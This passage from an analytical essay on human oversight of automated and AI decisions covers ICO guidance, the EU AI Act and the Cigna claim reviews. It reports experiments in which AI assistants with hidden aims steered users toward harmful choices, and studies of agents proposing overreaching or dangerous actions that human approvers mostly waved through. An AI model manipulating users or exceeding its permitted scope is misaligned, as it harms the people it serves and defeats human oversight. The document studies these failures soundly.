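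The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision isn't entirely automated if an officer could step in, even if the officer never does. For other organizations, ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that treat the human involvement in certain kinds of case as meaningful or not meaningful. They could use this power to close loopholes, or to make a clerk's click legally sufficient regardless of what the clerk had read, much as the North Carolina statute did for the signatures of patients who may not have understood what they signed.

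The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists what a human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
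- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot-checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. She must also act before the organization applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organization should record how the reviewer took part.

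As an example of meaningful human involvement, the guidance describes an HR manager who reviews the data from an automatic clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. A bank does not meet this standard if its software sets credit limits in real time and a human looks at a case only when the customer challenges the result.

Most of the conditions for informed consent have a counterpart on this list. The training requirement covers much of capacity and comprehension, and the requirement to consider the data resembles disclosure. But nothing on the list corresponds to voluntariness, so the list does not address the pressure on a clerk whose manager questions every exception.

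The ICO used to be more explicit about pressure on reviewers. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system. It also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its output. The new list is not exhaustive, so the ICO could still take pressure into account, but it would be better to say so.

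The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. The guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO plans to use it in preparing a statutory code of practice (ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)).

### Rejected with a human click

The ICO has also examined how human involvement works in recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI recruitment employers*. Most believed their software only supported decisions made by people. Hiring managers saw each candidate's suitability score, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who advanced. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers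 were unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

In the ICO's case study, a recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores and can read every candidate's answers. But she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made them.

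The same manager can therefore decide one candidate's application herself and merely approve the machine's decision on the next. An employer cannot prove that a particular approval was genuine by pointing to its procedures or to the manager's ability. In the case study, she also spends her time on the wrong people, candidates who are already doing well, while an error about a red candidate will probably end his application.

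Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of the remaining rejections got a proper review.

The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), has more reassuring figures. Among organizations that use AI, 84 percent say they check its outputs, 67 percent report significant checking, and only 2 percent report no oversight. However, these figures are self-reported, and the employers in the recruitment study would probably also have said that they checked outputs. The figures also cover AI use in general.

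According to the assessment, only 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digitized personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment notes that many organizations call their systems "decision support", and concludes that automated decisions are rare because humans remain involved. The recruitment study suggests another explanation, that some of these organizations use the label wrongly. They have a motive, since 91 percent of British adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

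### Designing for oversight

The rules in the GDPR and its British version concern particular decisions about people, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how AI systems are designed. It requires companies that build high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring or hiring, to design them so that humans can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organizations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

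Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, and requires builders to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This requirement is sensible but, as the coin-jar experiments suggest, weak. A clerk who knows about automation bias can still approve a mistaken refusal at the end of a long shift. A builder could do more by having her record her own view of an application before the system shows its recommendation.

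These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement that delayed them, which EU governments confirmed in May 2026. Until the duties apply, the European applicant has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

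### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-known example of nominal approval comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is on Cigna's list of those it accepts for the diagnosis. If it is not, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records the reporters had seen, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

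The 1.2-second average leaves room for only a few careful reviews. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If a proper review takes five minutes, the doctors could have reviewed at most 1,200 claims in that time, or 0.4 percent, with no time left even to click on the rest.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures, and that nobody lost care because of it, since the review took place after treatment. None of this shows that a doctor considered the patients' claims. A patient can still end up paying for a blood test he has already had, whether or not the software counts as AI.

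Cigna could offer a better defence, that its people had already made the decisions when they wrote the list. The ICO's draft guidance accepts a similar argument about a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to take, because its software then only applies a human's rule. But whether a test was medically necessary can depend on facts about the patient that a diagnosis code leaves out. And if people had already made the decisions, the doctor's approval would add nothing, so Cigna could not offer it as evidence of a medical review.

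In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead, including one that Cigna had broken the terms of health plans that required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

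If the reports are accurate, the doctors had the qualifications and authority that the ICO's list requires, and they acted before Cigna issued the rejections, but they did not review the claims. The rejections would have complied with a rule that covered only who approved them and whether that person was competent.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones. He also argued that the promise of oversight legitimizes flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm it should have rejected by saying a human will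 catch the mistakes, and can blame that human when she doesn't.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before going ahead. The public would then have a say in whether to accept the agency's case. Spector-Bagdady and London similarly argued that a patient's consent cannot make up for an unproven medical AI tool.

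The ICO's recruitment study and the reports about Cigna support the first part of his argument, at least for people who face many similar cases. Researchers have also begun to measure how often people approve AI agents' requests, which tests the same assumption more directly. The finding that 84 percent of organizations say they check AI outputs is weak evidence against him, because a check can miss errors.

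There is less evidence that oversight rules legitimize bad systems. Showing this would require finding organizations that adopted a system only because a human would sign off on its output. The employers in the ICO's study misdescribed what their software did, but they might have bought it anyway. Oversight rules can also expose a flawed arrangement. Without a law that makes human involvement matter, the ICO could not have told employers that their managers' rejections were really automated. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that the bank's formal decision did not exempt the score from the rules on automated decisions.

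But Green is right about the incentive. A British employer that can describe a rejection as a human decision does not have to offer the candidate the safeguards for automated ones. Adopting part of his proposal and putting the burden of proof on the organization would help. An organization that could not show that its reviewers catch errors would have to treat their decisions as automated and give the people affected the right to contest them.

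## The EU ban on manipulative AI and the experiments that bear on it

The test in data protection law is whether a human took a real part in a decision. A clerk who reads every file and uses her own judgment could pass that test even if an AI system had manipulated her judgment. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The ban comes closer to requiring voluntariness than anything in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

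The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how to interpret it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, penalties became available on 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect, and member states had until that month to name their enforcement authorities. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of the ban's conditions, so how strictly the authorities interpret them matters a great deal.

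### What the ban covers

Suppose an energy company's chatbot persuades a customer to switch to a tariff that will cost her €900 more a year. Whether the Act prohibits this depends first on how the chatbot persuaded her. The Act covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* uses the guidelines to explain these terms. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. EU media law already bans such techniques in advertising (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). A manipulative technique exploits a cognitive bias, a psychological weakness or a person's circumstances. The chatbot would be using a deceptive technique if it falsely claimed that the offer ends in ten minutes.

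The ban can apply even if the company intended none of this, which is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully". The guidelines soften this rule by excusing incidental results if the company took suitable precautions. They also exempt a chatbot that misleads people by making things up, if its provider has warned them that this can happen. This exemption seems too generous because it relies on users to spot the false statements.

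The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change what people do, and the final text added those that have that effect without being meant to. The distortion must appreciably impair the customer's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to choose something she would not otherwise have chosen.

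Finally, the choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors like its severity, its duration and how vulnerable the person is. Paying an extra €900 a year might be significant for a pensioner on a small income but not for a surgeon. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that "significant harm" is narrower than the "significant effect" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Political profiling, for instance, could affect citizens significantly without harming them significantly.

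The harm may also fall on someone other than the person whose behaviour the system distorted. If a vendor's system manipulated the bank clerk who approves loans into refusing one, the applicant's loss could count, although the law of undue influence would not help him. But the ban applies only if the vendor used one of the banned techniques, so it does not cover a clerk who trusts an honest recommendation too much.

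### Persuasion, transparency and consent

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects a person's autonomy. The chatbot may appeal to the customer's emotions if it does so openly and gives her accurate information. It may also recommend a tariff based on her preferences if it does so transparently.

Some hidden influence is also legal. According to Arthur Cox, the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Medical ethics would be stricter, since a patient can object to being secretly influenced even when it benefits her.

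The ban's conditions don't mention consent, though consent can be relevant to them. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment such as psychotherapy, and gives the patient's explicit consent as an example of what makes treatment lawful. Outside medicine, a person's agreement to be influenced would probably help a company less. The same recital covers people who know a technique is being used on them but cannot resist it, so the energy company could hardly defend itself by citing a line about "personalized influence" in the terms its customer accepted.

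### What would she have chosen otherwise?

The hardest condition to prove is that the customer would have chosen differently without the manipulation. Nadine Montgomery similarly had to show that she would have asked for a caesarean, and her obstetrician's own testimony established this. The energy customer is unlikely to have such helpful testimony. She may not know that anything improper happened, and her guess about what she would have done is no more reliable than a patient's.

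Property law eases this problem with a presumption of undue influence, which the ban lacks. The guidelines, however, require only a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. EU consumer law requires even less, since a commercial practice can be unfair if it is likely to influence an average consumer's decision, without proof that it changed a particular one. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks distortion has a similar meaning in the AI Act, but adds that the average consumer may be a poor guide when a system tailors its messages to one person.

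Researchers can study the manipulation's effect by dividing many people into groups at random and comparing the groups, since they cannot watch the same customer make the same decision both with and without it.

### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine making everyday decisions with the help of an AI assistant. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker that looked cheap but required a subscription the buyer's budget couldn't cover. The participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

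Each participant got one of three assistants, all built on the language model GPT-4o and supplied with the participant's personality traits. The first was neutral and had instructions to help. The second secretly pushed one of the harmful options. Its instructions awarded 100 points if the participant ended up preferring that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

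| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two financial figures.)

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates, which shows that a company would not have to teach its chatbot any particular tactic for it to cause harm. Sabour and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, because the second assistant also had instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with the participant's personality.

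Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. In the financial decisions, about 87 percent of those with the second assistant found it helpful, and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. With the third assistant, 29 percent mentioned such signs, so the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to see. More participants may have been suspicious, since nobody asked them directly.

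The effect could be smaller in real shops, because the money was imaginary and people may take less care over a fitness tracker they will never pay for. It could also be larger, because the researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to manipulate.

### Out-talking the experts

AI systems can also change people's minds without hidden tricks. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, tested AI systems against much better human persuaders than earlier studies had.

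In three of their four experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The best performers in every group except the members of the public could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

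| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

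The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. They also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and across the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is a good reason to distrust the guidelines' exemption for chatbots that come with a warning.

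In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also couldn't detect an effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about approvals, because a clerk who reads an AI system's case for refusing a loan decides within minutes, when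 the effect is strongest.

The ban would probably not cover most of this persuasion, even though the method beat world-class debaters. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to provide information, which is lawful if the information is accurate and the method is transparent, and a changed opinion about policy is not obviously a significant harm. Allowing this may be right for an argument between equals, since people should be free to hear a lot of facts. It is harder to accept when a clerk receives thirty-seven claims at once and has time to check only two.

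### Does telling people protect them?

The energy company could tell its customer that she is talking to an AI system, that the system is trying to sell her the more expensive tariff, or that the deadline in its last message is a pressure tactic. These disclosures give her different information, and there is no reason to expect them to work equally well.

Many proposed laws require only that AI-generated messages be labelled. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average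 of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so any true effect was probably small. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so they were not simply ignoring it. Older people were somewhat less persuaded when the message carried the AI label than when it carried the human label.

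In other studies, AI labels did make content less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, especially when the supposed human was an expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images had a small but clear effect, reducing belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

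The result for images makes sense because a photograph is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so its origin is material. Learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes does not make the argument any better or worse. By this reasoning, an AI label should matter most when a person has to take something on trust, as the clerk does whenever an AI system summarizes a file she cannot see.

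Warnings that a system is biased come closer to disclosing its aim. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side, which shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which the assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences. Participants' attitudes also moved towards the AI's position.

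Mor Naaman, one of the researchers in the later study, told Scientific American that they had also warned people of the bias before and after the task, and that "nothing helped". Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. A person given only a general warning must still work out which suggestions are biased and how far to correct for them, and the guessers in the coin-jar experiments did not correct enough either. Correcting may be even harder when writing, because a person who accepts a suggestion has just put the argument in her own essay.

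More specific disclosure has done better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

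People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. After adjusting for the topic of conversation, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is a large effect, and much more encouraging than the results for labels and general warnings.

It is hard to tell what produced the result, because the interface disclosed the aim and the technique together, and disclosing either alone might have been enough. The prominent notice about manipulation may also have led some people to report less change than they felt, because they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not test whether the same warnings would put people off good advice.

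Recognizing manipulation did not always make people resist it. Those who saw the disclosures did not resist in about 40 percent of their messages, and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent. Their trust in its motives fell more than their intention to act on its advice. An approver with a queue of cases to clear might likewise follow the advice of a system they distrust.

A company could not simply install this interface today, because it relied on access to the chatbot's plans. The chatbot had to choose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the interface displayed them. When two researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Disclosing the tactic therefore requires either access to the system's inner workings or much better detectors. Disclosing the aim can be easier, since the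 energy company knows which tariff it wants to sell.

### From the average to one person's choice

These experiments can show that a system influenced people, but not which people it influenced. In the financial decisions studied by Sabour and colleagues, the second assistant produced about 61 harmful switches per hundred cases and the neutral one about 28. Since the groups were alike on average, the hidden aim caused at least 33 of the 61, and up to 28 might have happened anyway. If someone who made a harmful switch went to court with no other evidence, the chance that the assistant had changed her choice would be at least 54 percent, just enough to meet a "more likely than not" standard. On the figures in the paper's abstract, the minimum drops to 43 percent, which is not enough. For the emotional decisions, the minimum is about 70 percent.

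These percentages don't distinguish a woman who had always wanted the subscription from one who had ruled it out before the conversation. A court would need evidence about the individual, such as her earlier ratings or a record of what the assistant told her. She may also have reacted differently from most people to the same words. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, point out that a sympathetic message can console one user and trap another, and an average would hide both effects.

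The size of an effect does not determine whether it is wrongful. A false deadline is wrongful even if only one customer in a thousand believes it. In the financial decisions, the neutral assistant moved people to the best option in 31.7 percent of cases, a large and welcome influence. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems moved people further than the debaters did, but someone who changes her mind because of thirty true facts has little reason to complain.

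Averages are more useful for deciding who should bear the burden of proof. If tests showed that the energy company's chatbot often moved customers to tariffs that were worse for them and better for the company, it would be reasonable to presume that the chatbot had impaired a particular customer's choice until the company showed otherwise.

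## Approving the actions of AI agents: three studies from 2026

An approver can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to manipulate her. Three studies published in 2026 measured how often people said yes when an AI agent asked for permission to do something dangerous, forbidden or unrequested.

Coding agents ask for permission often, because they write and run programs on the user's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees a prompt with the proposed command and allows or refuses it.

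### One dangerous command

In March 2026, users were approving 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company blamed approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to them. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

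A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are tired or careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 of them. Users also rejected 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't show that people spot dangerous plans better than dangerous commands.

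To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

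Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low figure. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, and in the same announcement it advertised how much more work customers get done that way. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, readily believed that constant requests for approval fail, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about the replacement's safety (Willison, 2026).

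The testers also worked in an artificial environment built for the study, so a deleted database would have had no consequences for them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who had already answered fifty prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work, or not understood the command.

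### Why people click yes

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they deal with permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default.

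Familiarity was the main reason people took less care. A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people rarely notice a habit forming. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Others blamed the number of requests, and one complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Several approved without much thought when they were in a hurry to deliver something. Although nobody had told them to approve, a deadline can have the same effect as the bank clerk's target of sixty decisions an hour.

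Some reasons for taking less care are sensible. Several interviewees paid less attention when they ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Others trusted an agent more after it had worked well for them. About 77 percent of respondents said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected.

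These are self-reports from volunteers whom the researchers recruited through contacts and social media. The self-reports are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which most people approved exactly the kind of command that respondents say they examine. The two groups may differ, but people can also easily believe they read carefully if no one has ever secretly tested them.

Reading prompts carefully may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had been running with prompts switched off, which users accept because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files, which is the kind of information a patient would need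 before consenting to surgery. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

### Spelling out the consequences

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile her suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the agent has put the raw invoice rows in the file, and she can't tell that from the prompt.

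*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of presenting such requests to 80 unpaid volunteers. Twenty people used each interface, and each person judged twelve proposals, six of which broke the user's instructions.

The first interface briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the request. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the consequence. It displayed the instructions at the top, highlighted the steps that mattered, and described their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send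 it to the auditor. It did not say that this broke the instructions, so the participant still had to make that judgment.

| Interface | Unsafe proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
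| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 points from the first interface to the last. Adding information accounted for 22.5 of those points, and organizing it accounted for the other 8. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimated that organizing the information reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but plausible values ranged from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis (publicly commit to it beforehand), and they describe it as exploratory.

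Comprehension rose by almost 25 points, much more than it did with teach-back for surgical patients, though the tests were different. But people took about twice as long with the log or the ledger as with the short description, and found both more demanding. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend almost an hour on them with the ledger, and might soon stop reading it.

People using the ledger still approved about a quarter of the unsafe proposals. The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on several linked steps, and participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one short statement may leave out too much in these cases. They also warn that people could trust a wrong summary, and want researchers to test this with deliberately false ones. The ledger reduces this danger by not relying on the agent's own account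 and by linking each claim to a record of what the agent did, though users must open the record to check the claim.

The figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because half of the proposals were unsafe. A person who sees an unsafe proposal every minute or so has good reason to stay alert, while a programmer may not see one for weeks. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, approved it far more often than these volunteers approved unsafe proposals. The commands and the people also differed, so rarity may not fully explain the difference.

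### What an approval is worth

A company that requires approval before an agent acts presumably thinks that approved actions are safer than unreviewed ones. How much safer they are depends on how often people approve safe proposals and how often they approve unsafe ones. The first rate divided by the second measures how strongly an approval indicates that an action is safe. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and an approval is no evidence of safety.

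With the short description, the ratio is 91.7 divided by 55.0, or about 1.7. With the ledger, it is 85.8 divided by 24.2, or about 3.5. The ratios for the other two interfaces are about 2.1 and 2.7.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and one in ten is unsafe. With the short description, people would approve 825 of the 900 sound proposals and 55 of the 100 unsafe ones. Unsafe actions would make up 55 of the 880 approved, or about 6 percent, compared with 10 percent of all proposals. With the ledger, people would approve about 772 sound proposals and 24 unsafe ones, so about 3 percent of approved actions would be unsafe.

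Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before approval, the odds that a proposal is sound are 9 to 1. An approval multiplies them by the ratio, so they become 15 to 1 with the short description and about 32 to 1 with the ledger. The same method makes it easy to calculate the odds after approval for a more or less reliable agent.

By this calculation, people with the ledger would stop about 31 more unsafe actions in every 1,000 proposals than people with the short description, but they would also refuse about 52 more sound ones. This is a good trade if a wrongly refused edit wastes a minute and an unsafe action exposes every customer's address, but a poor one if the agent can easily undo its mistakes.

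Mistaken refusals become a bigger problem when unsafe proposals are rare. If only one proposal in a hundred is unsafe and people using the ledger keep the same habits, about 95 percent of their refusals will be mistakes. A user who finds that she is nearly always wrong to refuse will probably refuse less often. Her ratio will then drift towards 1 even if she isn't lazy.

Anthropic does not report how often its testers approved ordinary commands, so one cannot calculate their exact ratio. But it was at most about 1.16, because they approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands and could not have approved more than 100 percent of the others. At best, their approval would reduce an unsafe share of 10 percent to 8.8 percent, or to about 9.5 percent for testers who had already answered 50 prompts. Approval of this kind is close to nominal, even though a person looked at each prompt.

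An organization could satisfy every item on the British regulator's draft list for meaningful human involvement and still have reviewers whose ratio is close to 1, because the list does not cover how many bad proposals they stop. But the ratio is an average for a particular set of unsafe proposals, so it would not show that a reviewer catches every dangerous deletion but misses every leak of private data. Calculating it also requires knowing independently which proposals were unsafe.

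### Deciding in advance

If people judge badly when an agent keeps interrupting them, letting them decide beforehand might help. A user could tell the agent once never to delete anything, instead of having to notice each deletion later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 Americans who did not work in software.

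The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finalized their travel plans. It proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for these tasks, such as booking the ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

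The 34 people in one group allowed or denied every action. For the 44 people in a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked them about the rest, including all seven overreach actions. The 35 people in the third group first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act.

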